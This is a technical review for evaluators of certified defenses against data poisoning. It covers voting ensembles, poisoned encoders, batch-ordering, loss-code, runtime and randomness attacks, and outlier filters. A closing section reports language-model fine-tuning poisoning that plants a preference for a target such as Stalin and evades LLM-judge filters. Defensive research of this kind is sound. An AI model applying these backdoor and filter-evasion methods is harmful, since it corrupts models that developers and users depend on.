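No one appears to have published a test of a poisoning-certified ensemble built on a poisoned pretrained model. Jia, Liu and Gong tested their encoder against PatchGuard, which certifies predictions against any patch up to a given size on the test image. Certified accuracy was zero, and the attack still succeeded on 46% to 60% of images. But PatchGuard does not take a vote among models trained on different parts of the training data. Ghitu and Wicker ran attacks against their ensembles, but the attacks poisoned the preference data, not the base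 model.

The closest experiment is in *PoisonedEncoder* (2022), which attacks an encoder through its unlabelled training images. As a defense, the paper extends bagging to pretraining by training 100 encoders, each on a random subsample of 500 images, then building a classifier on each encoder and taking a vote. In the paper's default setting, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time without a defense, and bagging reduced this to zero. But every base model has its own encoder, so the experiment does not show what happens when they all share a poisoned one.

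The missing experiment would take little effort for images. An evaluator could use the code that Jia, Liu and Gong released to backdoor an encoder, train 50 linear classifiers on its features, and record how many triggered images get the attacker's label and the certified radius for each. Until someone does this, the claim that a poisoned encoder produces large radii for wrong labels is an inference from how the attack works and from its success against single classifiers.

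### Remedies and what they cost

The developer can check that downloaded weights are the ones the original provider released by comparing their cryptographic hash with the one the provider published. This takes almost no effort and stops one of the attackers in *BadEncoder*, a third party who alters a well-known encoder and uploads it again. The check does not help if the provider is malicious or trained on poisoned web pages. Inspecting the model is not a reliable substitute. In *BadEncoder*, one detector flagged none of the backdoored classifiers and another did no better than guessing. The evaluator should list every pretrained file that the pipeline loads, including any used to clean or filter the data, and ask who could have changed it or the data it was trained on.

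*PoisonedEncoder* found that further training on clean images made the attack less successful without making the encoder less useful. However, this defense provides no provable guarantee, and it requires a large set of images known to be clean, which takes a lot of manual work to collect.

**Training from scratch** removes the trusted model. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, giving up SS-DPA's shared features lowers accuracy by about 21 percentage points. Training from scratch is much less practical for language models. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a 1-billion-parameter model needs 20 billion tokens, so training 500 of them on separate data would take 10 trillion. A developer with only 50,000 examples of tool use can't train even one of them from scratch.

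**Using several encoders.** The developer can divide k base models equally among m encoders, so that a poisoned encoder affects only k/m votes. If R is the ordinary DPA radius, the prediction survives e poisoned encoders and r changes to the training set as long as

e × k/m + r ≤ R

With 50 base models and five encoders, each encoder affects ten votes, so the 30-to-11 vote, with its radius of 9, can't withstand one poisoned encoder. With ten encoders, each affects five votes, so the same vote can withstand one poisoned encoder plus four changes to the training set. However, the developer has to run all ten encoders on every input, and the weaker ones will lower accuracy.

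This arithmetic also assumes that the attacker can't poison all the encoders at once. Two companies that train on the same web crawl may take in the same poisoned pages, and two fine-tuned versions of CLIP share whatever is wrong with the original. The evaluator should group encoders that have a common ancestor or data source and count each group as one encoder. Few developers will be able to find ten good encoders that are independent in this sense.

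Bagging the pretraining data, as *PoisonedEncoder* does, extends the certificate to the encoder, but it lowered accuracy from about 71% to 43% with CIFAR-10 as the pretraining data and from about 64% to 42% with Tiny ImageNet. Even a unanimous vote of 100 encoders would certify a prediction, at 99.9% confidence, against only about 50 poisoned images out of 50,000. The backdoor version of the attack poisons 1% of the images, or 500, so the certificate would not cover it, although the ensemble might still stop it in practice.

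## Checking batch order, training code, hyperparameters and randomness

A developer who trains every base model from scratch doesn't have to trust a pretrained model, but still has to trust the training code, the hyperparameters, the batch order and the random numbers used in training. Tampering with any of these, like tampering with a pretrained model, uses none of the poisoning budget.

### Training as a fixed function of a set

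DPA's theorem assumes that the same set of samples always produces the same base model, regardless of their order. To make neural networks meet this assumption, Levine and Feizi sort the samples in each part of the training set by their pixel values and labels. They also set the random seed to the part's number before training each base model. Using the same seed for every model would satisfy the theorem too, but different seeds make the base models' errors overlap less, which makes the ensemble more accurate.

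Resetting the seed for every base model matters because otherwise one poisoned sample can affect models that never train on it. Suppose a script sets the seed once and then trains 50 models in turn, each on its own part of the data, drawing on one stream of random numbers. If an attacker inserts a sample into part 3, shuffling that part uses more random numbers, so models 4 to 50 start at a different point in the stream. The inserted sample therefore changes 48 models, counting model 3.

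Ordinary training also departs from the theorem's assumptions. GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. A run that resumes after a crash may reshuffle the data or lose the optimizer's internal state. Early stopping based on accuracy on a pooled validation set makes the base models share data. If training stops after a fixed time, the result depends on how busy the machine was.

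Accidental noise does not necessarily make the radius wrong. With the same random events but no poisons, the unaffected parts would have produced the same models, so the vote-counting argument still holds for any one outcome of those events. The developer can claim the radius in this sense if nobody influenced the noise and the data in one part cannot affect the noise in another. But a rerun will give different models whether or not anyone tampered with the first run, so nobody can check the training by repeating it.

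### Changing only the order of the data

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of examples. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) attacked models without adding, altering or relabelling any data. Let θ₁ be the weights at the start of one pass through the data, η the learning rate and L₁ to L_N the losses on the N batches. The weights at the end are approximately

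θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ₁) + η² Σⱼ Σ_{i<j} ∇²Lⱼ(θ₁) ∇Lᵢ(θ₁)

The first sum is the same for any batch order, but the second depends on the order because it combines each batch with the batches before it. The attacker picks an order that makes the second sum work against learning.

The attacker must control something that delivers data to the model, such as the file system, a storage service or the sampling code. In the black-box version, they cannot see the model and know nothing about the data beforehand. They train a small substitute model on the batches passing through and use its losses to rank the examples. The table gives the test accuracy at each model's best epoch, with ranges over four ways of ordering the data.

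| Attacker's change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews (news articles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Reorder whole batches | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Regroup examples into different batches | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |

In the regrouping attack, the image models did best in the first epoch, while the attacker was still collecting data, and were close to random guessing in almost every later epoch. Reordering whole batches left the image models' training accuracy above 99%, so the training log would have looked normal. Tampering with a single epoch set a model back for more than 90 epochs.

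The same access can plant a backdoor. The attacker selects clean images whose combined effect on the weights resembles that of images with a trigger. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who could see the model got their chosen label on 91% of triggered test images, and an attacker who couldn't see it got that label on up to 68%. With another trigger, the rates were only 34% and 18%, respectively. Success also varied widely between target classes.

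All these attacks have a symmetric difference of zero. DPA's sorting and fixed seeds leave only one correct order, so an evaluator can check whether examples reached the model in that order. Ordinary shuffling has no single correct order. A compromised storage layer can still deliver something different after sorting, and if all the base models read from that layer, the attacker can affect every vote. DPA's small parts may limit the backdoor. With 50 parts, each CIFAR-10 base model has only about 1,000 images, and Shumailov and colleagues expect the backdoor to work better on larger datasets because the attacker has more images to choose from. They tested single models, not voting ensembles.

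### Code, runtimes and hyperparameters

DPA's theorem holds for any deterministic training function, including one that an attacker has sabotaged. Suppose malicious code plants the same backdoor in all 50 base models but trains each on its own part of the data. Nine insertions still can't change the winner of a 30-to-11 vote, so the certificate is true. But it only guarantees that the prediction matches what the same malicious code would produce from clean data, and the developer needs it to match what untampered code would produce.

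The certificate is false if the code lets one part's data influence another part's model. The one-point rerun test can detect this kind of leak, but it won't detect the backdoor, which is present in both runs.

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) planted backdoors by changing only the code that computes the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Their attacker knows the general task but never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. During training, the altered code makes copies of some inputs with the trigger added, and adds a penalty to the loss when the model doesn't give those copies the attacker's label.

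An ImageNet model trained this way had the same accuracy on ordinary images as a clean one, 65.3%, and gave the attacker's label to 99% of images containing the trigger. In another attack, the trigger was the name of Ed Wood, a director known for terrible films, so the attacker didn't need to alter the input. The model rated 98% of film reviews that mentioned him as positive.

Base models usually share a training script, so one altered function can affect every vote and, like a poisoned encoder, produce a large radius for the wrong label. Software tests would probably miss the change. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in three popular code repositories checked the shape of the loss but not its value. The attack also slows training and uses more memory, but a developer would notice only if they knew how much time and memory normal training takes.

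The attacker can also work below the developer's code. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) compromised the runtime, the software that carries out the training operations, with an extension that looks for an invisible mark on training images. It repeats each marked image in later batches and amplifies its effect on the weights. With one poisoned image in CIFAR-10, a standard backdoor attack succeeded 0.3% of the time without the extension and 97.2% with it. On ImageNet, the success rate rose from 0.1% to 92.9%.

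This increase is less serious for DPA than for a single model. The proof already assumes that one poison controls one vote, so making the poison stronger within its own base model gains the attacker nothing extra. But if a developer trains several base models in the same process, the extension could keep the marked image and insert it into the training of the others, so that a single poison could take all 50 votes. Training each model in a fresh process, with access only to its own part of the training data, makes this much harder, but doesn't stop an extension that sabotages every model separately. Rahaman and colleagues also describe attacks that need no marked image, including one that flips the labels of a chosen subpopulation during training.

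There is less evidence on tampering with hyperparameters. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) lists it as a threat but assumes an attacker with full access to the developer's IT infrastructure, who could replace the finished model instead. Editing a shared configuration file might take less access and would affect every base model. Hyperparameter tampering is one of the easier forms of tampering to catch, because the evaluator can compare a short list of settings with the ones the developer approved.

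### Corrupted randomness

Many networks train with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step. In *Dropout Attacks*, Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023) let an attacker control only which units to switch off. An attacker who could not see the labels reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10–12%, about the level of random guessing. An attacker who could see the labels cut the precision of a chosen CIFAR-100 class (the share of images the network assigned to the class that belonged to it) from 81.7% to 47.1% without lowering overall accuracy.

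Auditing tools tend to miss altered dropout because it still switches off the expected number of units. Recording every choice of units takes a lot of resources, and a cloud provider accused of tampering can blame chance. DPA's fixed seeds rule out that excuse because anyone can recompute which units the training run should have switched off.

The evaluator needs to know how the developer chose the random numbers, as well as what they were. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) considers an attacker who must use the prescribed algorithm and data and controls only the randomness. The paper proves that such an attacker can plant a backdoor in certain models built on random features. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect it, even given the training data, the random numbers and the finished model. Using the part's number as the seed for a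 standard generator leaves the attacker no choice of seed. An unexplained seed such as 8,401,733 is less reassuring, because someone may have tried millions of seeds to find one that suited them.

Bagging depends on randomness more directly, because Jia and colleagues' proof assumes that every training point is equally likely to enter a subsample. In the earlier example with 50,000 images, subsamples of 500 and a vote gap of 0.5, the radius is 28 because altered images must stay in fewer than 25% of subsamples. If the sampler picks those images twice as often as it should, they appear in

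1 − (1 − 2 × 28/50,000)^500 ≈ 43%

of subsamples. Against an attacker whose images get this treatment, the proof supports a radius of only 14.

An ordinary programming mistake could cause this bias. Suppose the developer stores 50,000 images in ten files of unequal size, and the sampler picks a file at random and then an image from it. Images in a file of 2,500 are drawn twice as often as they should be, so an attacker would want to upload to a small file.

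Choosing between several honest runs also weakens bagging's guarantee. A developer who trains 100 bagged ensembles with different seeds and reports the one with the best certified accuracy can't claim 99.9% confidence, because the chance that at least one of the 100 certificates is wrong could be as high as 10%.

In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) attacked certificates that cover small changes to test inputs. These certificates are computed by adding Gaussian noise many times and counting the predictions. The researchers altered a widely used random number generator, changing at most a few of every 64 bits. In the strongest version of the attack, the reported radius was more than double the correct one for 18% of the images compared, and in the worst case it was 81 times too large. The tests recommended by NIST, the US standards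 agency, failed to detect the attack. *RAB* uses the same radius formula with noise added to training images, so a corrupted generator could plausibly inflate its poisoning certificates too, but the researchers did not test this.

### Attackers who watch the model between updates

Many developers retrain regularly on new data, which lets an attacker study the current model before choosing the next poisons. DPA covers some of these attackers, because its theorem holds regardless of when or why the attacker chose each poison. If the developer retrains from scratch every month, a radius of 9 covers nine poisons in total across all updates, whether they all arrived in January or the attacker adapted each one to the latest model.

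If the developer continues training from last month's weights, deleted data can still affect the current model. The vote-counting argument then holds only if each base model continues from its own earlier weights and the budget counts every poisoned example that has ever been in that model's part of the training data.

A bigger difficulty arises when honest data depends on the model. Suppose users rate a chatbot's answers, and the developer trains on the ratings. Nine poisoned entries in January may change the answers that thousands of honest users see and rate in February. The February dataset then differs by thousands of entries from what it would have been without the poisoning, so a certificate with a radius of 9 doesn't cover it.

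Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, give what they believe is the first general method for certifying against attackers who adapt during training. The model updates its weights after every example. Each example is poisoned with a fixed probability, and the attacker sees all the weights so far before choosing the poison from an allowed set. In the simplest case, where the model estimates an average, an attacker who sees that the current estimate is too high can push it higher.

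The certificate limits the long-run average of a loss ℓ that the attacker wants to raise:

average loss ≤ max over θ and z of [ ℓ(θ) + E λ(θ′) − λ(θ) ]

Here θ′ is the weights after the next update, E is the average over the randomness in that update, and λ is any function the defender chooses. The bound holds because changes in λ cancel out over a long run, so adding them to the loss leaves its average unchanged, and an average can't exceed the maximum. It is hard to find a λ that makes the maximum both small and possible to compute. Bose and colleagues use quadratic functions for λ.

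One study computed certificates for linear classifiers that separate two classes of images from MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) or CIFAR-10, with 1% to 5% of the training data poisoned. The losses under three kinds of attack stayed below the certified limits. The study also tested a linear model that predicts human ratings of a language model's responses. Badly chosen hyperparameters gave weaker certificates and made the attacks more damaging, so someone who can change the hyperparameters can help a poisoner.

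Unlike DPA's guarantee, this one limits average loss and does not protect any particular prediction. The attacker chooses the content of each poisoned example but not when it arrives, so they can't concentrate the poison in one week. Computing the bound requires the distribution of the honest data, which a developer seldom knows in advance, so Bose and colleagues chose hyperparameters using similar tasks. The ratings model takes its features from BERT, a pretrained language model that the proof assumes is trustworthy. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work.

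### Controls and what they miss

Reproducible builds let others compile a program's source code and confirm that they get the same file the developer installed. This can expose tampering with the compiled program but not malicious source code. Rahaman and colleagues add that signatures and reproducible builds authenticate a package without checking what it does to the model's weights during training. Runtimes also rewrite the training operations to suit the hardware, and there is no public reference to compare the result against. Five malware scanners failed to flag a malicious extension. Someone who understands the training code therefore has to review it, particularly the loss computation and data loading.

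An evaluator can use logged seeds to recompute the shuffling, dropout choices and starting weights, but this doesn't help if the evaluator uses the same corrupted generator. Running a second implementation of the generator from the same seed and comparing the outputs would expose altered bits that statistical tests miss.

The strongest check on the training machines is for an independent party to retrain some base models with their own copies of the data and software, then compare the weights byte for byte. If an attacker has tampered with every model, retraining one is enough to reveal the tampering. But an attacker can overturn the 30-to-11 vote by altering only ten of the 50 models. The chance of missing all ten is about 8% if the independent party retrains ten models at random, and 0.3% if they retrain 20. The developer should publish hashes of all 50 models before anyone picks the sample,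 so that nobody can swap in clean copies afterwards. The independent party can retrain every model if the ensemble is as quick to train as Levine and Feizi's 50 CIFAR-10 models.

Retraining does not expose a backdoor if both parties run the same backdoored script or install the same malicious package, because they will get identical backdoored models. Using different software avoids this, but small rounding differences then grow during training and the weights no longer match. The two parties can still compare accuracy and predictions, but a blind backdoor barely changes either on ordinary inputs.

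To limit the damage from tampering that these checks miss, the developer can train groups of base models on separately built systems. The arithmetic is the same as for several encoders, and systems that install the same malicious package count as one system.

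## Testing bounds for outlier filters that are fitted to poisoned data

A sanitization defense trains a single model rather than several that vote, so any guarantee has to come from limiting the harm that points can do after passing the filter. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang derived such a limit in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. The limit is much stronger when the attacker can't influence the filter than when the developer fits the filter to poisoned data.

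### Deriving the bound

The defender trains a linear classifier with weights θ, which predicts label +1 or −1 from the sign of ⟨θ, x⟩. The attacker sees the n clean training points, knows the defender's method, and adds εn points of their own. At ε = 0.3, the attacker adds 3,902 points to the 13,007 images of MNIST-1-7, which contains only the ones and sevens from MNIST. Training minimizes the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩), which is never negative and is at least 1 for any misclassified point. An average loss of 0.07 therefore means an error rate of at most 7%.

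The points that pass the filter form the feasible set F. Steinhardt and colleagues combine two filters, both based on the centre μ_y of each class y (the average of its points). The sphere filter keeps a point if it is close enough to the centre of its own class:

‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y

The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two centres, the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart:

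|⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_₋y⟩| ≤ s_y

Here μ_₋y is the centre of the other class, and the developer chooses the thresholds r_y and s_y.

The attacker wants to maximize the test loss, but the defender chooses θ to minimize the training loss. The worst case is hard to compute because the two sides are optimizing different quantities. Three steps replace them with a single quantity:

1. Replace the test loss with the average training loss on the clean points. The two are close if the dataset is large and the weights are kept small.
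2. Add the loss on the poisoned points that pass the filter. No loss is negative, so the total can only go up.
3. Assume that the defender trains on all the clean points, including any that the filter would have removed.

The worst-case test loss is then at most approximately

M = max over D_p ⊆ F of min over θ of (1/n) × (total loss of θ on D_c ∪ D_p)

where D_c is the clean data and D_p the poison. This still requires a search over every possible set of poisons. But suppose the attacker could choose the poison after seeing the finished model. That can only help the attacker, and the best choice is then easy to find: εn copies of whichever feasible point has the highest loss. So for any θ at all, M is at most

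U(θ) = (average loss of θ on D_c) + ε × (highest loss of θ on any point in F)

If some model has an average clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 0.2 on every feasible point, then the bound at ε = 0.3 is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09.

An online algorithm searches for the θ with the smallest U. It starts with all weights at zero. Then, εn times, it finds the feasible point with the highest loss under the current weights, records U(θ), and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the clean data and on that point. The smallest U it records is the upper bound.

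The εn points the algorithm finds along the way also form an attack. An evaluator can add them to the clean data, retrain, and measure the total loss. This loss is a lower bound on M, because M is the maximum over all sets of poison. A conference reviewer of *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* at first doubted this because the algorithm's intermediate points need not be part of an optimal solution, but later accepted that the bound holds even if they aren't.

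The gap between the two bounds is at most the algorithm's average regret, which is how much worse its successive weights did on average than the best fixed weights would have. With a suitable step size, the average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(εn). If the gap is small, no attack could raise M's combined training loss much further.

### Two assumptions and a need for clean data

Steps 1 and 3 are approximations, and the bound holds only if both are good ones. Step 1 assumes that the model doesn't overfit. MNIST-1-7 has far more images than pixels per image, so this assumption is safer there than for Dogfish, which has 1,800 dog and fish images, each represented by 2,048 features from a pretrained network.

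Step 3 assumes that the filter keeps the clean points that matter. Steinhardt and colleagues mention thresholds that would remove 30% of the data, so an evaluator should train on clean data with and without the filter and compare the results. That check doesn't cover an attacker who shifts the filter so that it removes useful clean points. Koh and colleagues note that their later attacks don't exploit this either, which favours the defender.

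Another reviewer warned that readers might misinterpret the word "certificate". The warning is fair, because DPA's theorem has no approximate steps. The bound also requires a convex loss, so it does not apply to neural networks trained end to end.

The need for clean data is the larger restriction. A developer can compute DPA's radius from whatever data they receive, but computing U(θ) requires the dataset as it was before the attack. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore present the bound as a way to assess a filter on known datasets during design, not as a guarantee for a deployed model.

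For a deployed model, a simpler check provides much of the same information as the bound. Suppose an attacker has added 3% poison, and the developer sets aside a random sample of the poisoned data before filtering or training. If the model gets 25% of that sample wrong, its error on clean data is between about 23% and 26%, apart from sampling error, because under 3% of the sample is poison. The developer can see that the model is bad, but not how to repair it. The bound is useful earlier, when the developer is deciding whether to rely on a filter.

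### True centres and estimated centres

The strongest results are for an oracle filter, which uses the true class centres. Developers can't build this filter because they don't know the true centres and have to estimate them from poisoned data. The oracle's results show the best that this kind of filter could do.

| Dataset | Poison added | Error without poison | Certified limit, true centres | Highest error in attacks, true centres | Error under attack, estimated centres |
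|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 30% | 1% | 7% | 4% or less | 40% |
| Dogfish | 30% | 1% | 10% | 4% or less | 22% |
| IMDB film reviews | 3% | 12% | no useful limit | 23% | not tested |

The 40% on MNIST-1-7 and the certified 7% apply to different filters, so they do not contradict each other. But a developer who quoted the 7% for a filter with estimated centres would be badly wrong.

The attack works by moving the centres. In a two-dimensional example, class A is centred at (0, 0) and class B at (4, 0), with equal numbers of points in each. The attacker adds 30% poison, all labelled A, at (6, 5.3), beyond the centre of B. With the true centres, the slab filter would remove these points because their slab score is 24, well above the 16 that a point at B's centre would get if labelled A.

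However, the poison now makes up three-eighths of the points labelled A, so the estimated centre of A moves three-eighths of the way towards the poison, to about (2.25, 2). This rotates the line between the estimated centres, and the slab with it. The direction from A's estimated centre to the poison is now almost exactly at right angles to that line, so the poison's slab score is close to zero. The poison's distance from the centre of A has also fallen from 8 to 5, so it passes the sphere filter more easily. The classifier then trains on many points labelled A that lie on the far side of B. In the attack on MNIST-1-7, nearly all the poison was likewise in one place, far beyond the other class's centre.

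With 5% poison, only one-eleventh of the points labelled A would be poison, so the centre would move much less. Poison at the same horizontal position would have to be about 15 from the estimated centre, instead of 5, to get a slab score of zero, and the sphere filter would be much more likely to remove it. This fits the experiments, where Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets with estimated centres at up to 5% poison. For MNIST-1-7, the training loss in that range was at most 0.12, which corresponds to an error of at most 12%.

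The bound for estimated centres is less reliable than the one for true centres, even within that range. The feasible set depends on the poison, so the attacker's best choice is no longer many copies of one point. For a two-class linear classifier, the worst poison needs at most four distinct points, and their best positions can be computed efficiently once the share of poison at each point is fixed. Steinhardt and colleagues tried many random combinations of shares and kept the most damaging. If the search missed the worst combination, the reported bound is too low.

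An evaluator testing such a filter has to refit it after adding the poison, and should use an attack designed to shift it. In Koh and colleagues' experiments on MNIST-1-7 at 30% poison, a gradient-based attack that treated the filter as fixed raised the error by 1.1 percentage points. Updating the attack as the filter shifted raised the error by 7.5 points, while the specialized attack from the 2017 paper had raised it by 39 points.

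### Evading five filters at 3% poison

Few attackers can add 30% to a dataset. In the attacks that raised the error to 24% on Enron and 29% on IMDB, Koh and colleagues limited the attacker to 3%. They tested five filters, each fitted to the poisoned data and set to remove 5% of the points in each class:

- The L2 filter (the sphere filter under another name) removes points far from their class centre.
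- The slab filter works as above.
- The loss filter trains a model on everything and removes the points it fits badly.
- The SVD filter finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data and removes points that lie far outside them.
- The nearest-neighbour filter removes points that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

The last three are sensitive to small groups of points, so the attack evades them by concentrating the poison. A poisoned point with several others beside it has near neighbours, and the model has more reason to fit a whole cluster than a single stray point. Concentration costs the attacker nothing in effectiveness. Koh and colleagues proved that, for a two-class linear classifier and a fixed, convex feasible set, any model an attacker can produce with many different poisons can also be produced with copies of just two points, one in each class.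 (A little noise in each copy defeats the removal of exact duplicates.)

Small clusters barely affect the L2 and slab filters, which depend on class averages. Against these filters, the attack uses constrained optimization to search for the most damaging points that the filters would accept. The full problem is too hard to solve exactly, so Koh and colleagues developed three approximations. The fastest took 27 seconds on two processor cores to find poison that raised the Enron error to 17%, while the slowest took 286 minutes.

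Two of the approximations first choose a bad model that fits the clean data reasonably well, then search for poison that would lead the defender to learn it. Because the poison fits that model, the loss filter doesn't flag it. A version of the 2017 attack that didn't choose a model first raised the error on Enron to only 10% against the loss filter.

None of this broke a certificate. The 2017 method had certified only the sphere and slab filters on MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish. Koh and colleagues' new attack hardly changed the error on MNIST-1-7 and raised it from 1% to 8% on Dogfish. They describe these results as consistent with the earlier bounds. Enron and IMDB never had a useful certificate, and the loss, SVD and nearest-neighbour filters had none for any dataset. Whether the 2017 method can be extended to those filters is an open question.

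The attacks on text also show a different weakness from the one on MNIST-1-7. The feasible set in these datasets is so large that an attacker can place harmful points inside it without moving the filter. At 3% poison the centres hardly move, and most of the damage on Enron remained when the attack treated the filter as fixed. IMDB was vulnerable even when the filter used the true centres.

### Predicting which datasets a filter can protect

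Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, looked for properties that explain these differences. They scored each point with a cleanly trained model, using ⟨θ, x⟩, and computed the gap between the two classes' average scores. They compared this gap with the spread of scores within a class and with the full range of scores an attacker's points could have. Datasets where the gap is large relative to both should be harder to poison.

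The table shows their results for linear classifiers with no filter and 3% poison.

| Dataset | Error without poison | Increase from the best attack (points) | Gap ÷ spread | Gap ÷ attacker's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

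The last row shows that high clean accuracy does not make a dataset hard to poison. Removing the 3% of emails closest to the decision boundary reduced the clean error to almost zero but left the model just as easy to poison.

When Suya and colleagues added the sphere and slab filters to Enron, the gap relative to the attacker's range rose from 0.01 to 0.11. The best attack still raised the error to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without a filter. The filters had reduced the attacker's range, but the two classes overlapped as much as before. Both ratios are quick to compute on a clean sample, so an evaluator can use them to decide whether to test a filter further. They are only a guide, because Suya and colleagues found a correlation and did not establish a cause.

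### Robust estimation

One response to these attacks is to look for the effect poison must have on training, instead of for unusual points. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) uses the gradient of each training point, which describes how that point would change the model's weights. A small number of poisons can move the model far only if their gradients are large and point in a similar direction. Sever trains a model, finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes the points whose gradients extend furthest along it, and trains again.

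The method has a proven error bound, which assumes that the loss is convex and that the gradients of the clean points have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, whatever the model's weights. If an attacker replaces a share ε of the data, then with probability at least 9/10 the final model's true loss exceeds the best possible by at most a term for imperfect training plus a constant times σ√ε × r, where r is the radius of the set of allowed weights. The bound doesn't grow with the number of features, whereas the error of many older robust estimators grows with the square root of that number. This matters for a dataset like Enron, which has over 5,000 features.

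However, an evaluator can't easily turn this into a percentage, because the theorem doesn't state the constant and σ describes the clean data, which the developer doesn't have. Estimating σ from the observed data is risky because poison increases the variance. Diakonikolas and colleagues add that real data often varies a great deal in a few directions, which makes σ large and the guarantee weak.

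On the Enron dataset, with 1% poison generated by Koh and colleagues' method, Sever's worst error was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other filters. At 3% poison, Sever's worst error rose to 13.5%. Some poisoned points had escaped the filter because the model initially classified them correctly, which gave them a gradient of zero. Sever could detect them only after it had removed other poisoned points. A third round of filtering reduced the error on the six worst attacks to 7.4% or less.

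These results are good but not certified. The experiments used a simplified version of Sever that removes a fixed share of points in each round, and Diakonikolas and colleagues set that share using the true amount of poison. They also added the third round after seeing which attacks succeeded. The attacks came from a method designed to evade other filters. The tests included the settings that did the most harm to Sever, but an attack built specifically against it might do more.

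Koh and colleagues suggest that a more basic reason why linear classifiers are so easy to poison is that the hinge loss has no upper limit, so a few extreme points can outweigh many ordinary ones. If the developer could minimize the number of errors directly, an attacker who controlled 3% of the data could add only about 3 percentage points to the training error. But minimizing errors directly is computationally hard in general, and a loss with an upper limit may leave training stuck at a bad solution, which an attacker could try to bring about.

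### Filters fitted to trusted data

A developer who has some data that the attacker couldn't tamper with can compute the class centres from that data alone. Poisoned points then can't rotate the slab, so the simpler bound for a fixed feasible set applies. The developer could also use the trusted data in place of the clean data when computing U(θ), and so estimate the bound for the real system, not only for a benchmark.

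Both uses require the trusted data to resemble the rest of the clean data. If a company's trusted emails all come from its own staff, the filter may remove honest emails from customers, and the estimated clean loss will be wrong for those emails. A developer with a large, representative trusted set could train on it alone. Koh and colleagues consider it an open question whether a small trusted set can stop attackers without rejecting too much unusual but honest data.

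Some developers have no trusted data and try to extract it from the poisoned set. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) proposes Meta-Sift, which is based on the observation that a model trained only on clean data has a high loss on poisoned examples. Across the attacks tested, it can select about 5% of a dataset as clean within minutes. But the selection depends on data the attacker has influenced, so it doesn't give the developer a fixed feasible set. The paper also raises the question of whether an attacker who knows the method could get poison into the selected subset. When assessing a certificate, the evaluator should treat the selected data as untrusted.

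### Filtering fine-tuning data for language models

Developers who fine-tune language models also filter their data, often by asking another model to judge each example. No bound like the one above exists for these filters, because the models are not convex and nobody has a usable description of every text that a judge would accept. The evidence about these filters therefore comes from attacks.

A language-model judge was one of the 11 data-level defenses that failed to stop the sentiment attack by Draganov and colleagues. The researchers told it how the attack worked and which person, country or religion the poison was meant to promote. It flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, similar to the false-alarm rates on clean data. With comparable instructions, judges had caught every poisoned example from several older, less subtle attacks.

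The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4.1, after fine-tuning on the filtered data, named the target when asked for its favourite in the relevant category. Models trained on clean data almost never named the target.

| Target | 10% of examples removed at random | Informed judge | Every response paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
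| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |

Another defense was a classifier trained on examples of the actual poison, which a real developer would not have. In tests on the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, it stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

In most of these experiments, every training example was poisoned. This is realistic if a developer gets a whole dataset from one malicious supplier, and a DPA-style certificate that counts examples couldn't cover such an attack either. The results are weaker evidence about an attacker who controls 3% of the examples, particularly since this attack depends on the share of examples that are poisoned. Draganov and colleagues didn't formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

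Questioning the finished model worked better than filtering its data. When the researchers asked models directly about their preferences, a judge found something wrong in every evaluation of the ordinary attack, but also in 30% of the evaluations of a clean model. Questioning was much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

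## Finding which test inputs are left uncovered, and who can force abstention

Unlike outlier filters, voting ensembles can certify individual predictions. But they never certify every prediction, and an attacker will look for the uncertified inputs.

### Reading a certified-accuracy curve as an attacker would

DPA's median radius of 9 on CIFAR-10 means that about half the test images are wrong or uncertified at a budget of 10. Wang and colleagues retrained the 50-part ensemble as a baseline for finite aggregation. The retrained ensemble misclassified 29.85% of the test images before any attack, and the rest divide as follows.

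| Poisoning budget | Correct and certified | Correct but uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.85% | 2.30% |
| 5 | 58.07% | 12.08% |
| 10 | 46.44% | 23.71% |
| 15 | 33.46% | 36.69% |
| 20 | 19.36% | 50.79% |

The right-hand column shows the attacker's possible targets. Even one poison leaves 230 of the 10,000 test images uncertified. The developer has no guarantee for an uncertified image, but the image isn't necessarily vulnerable, because the proof assumes that one poison controls a whole vote.

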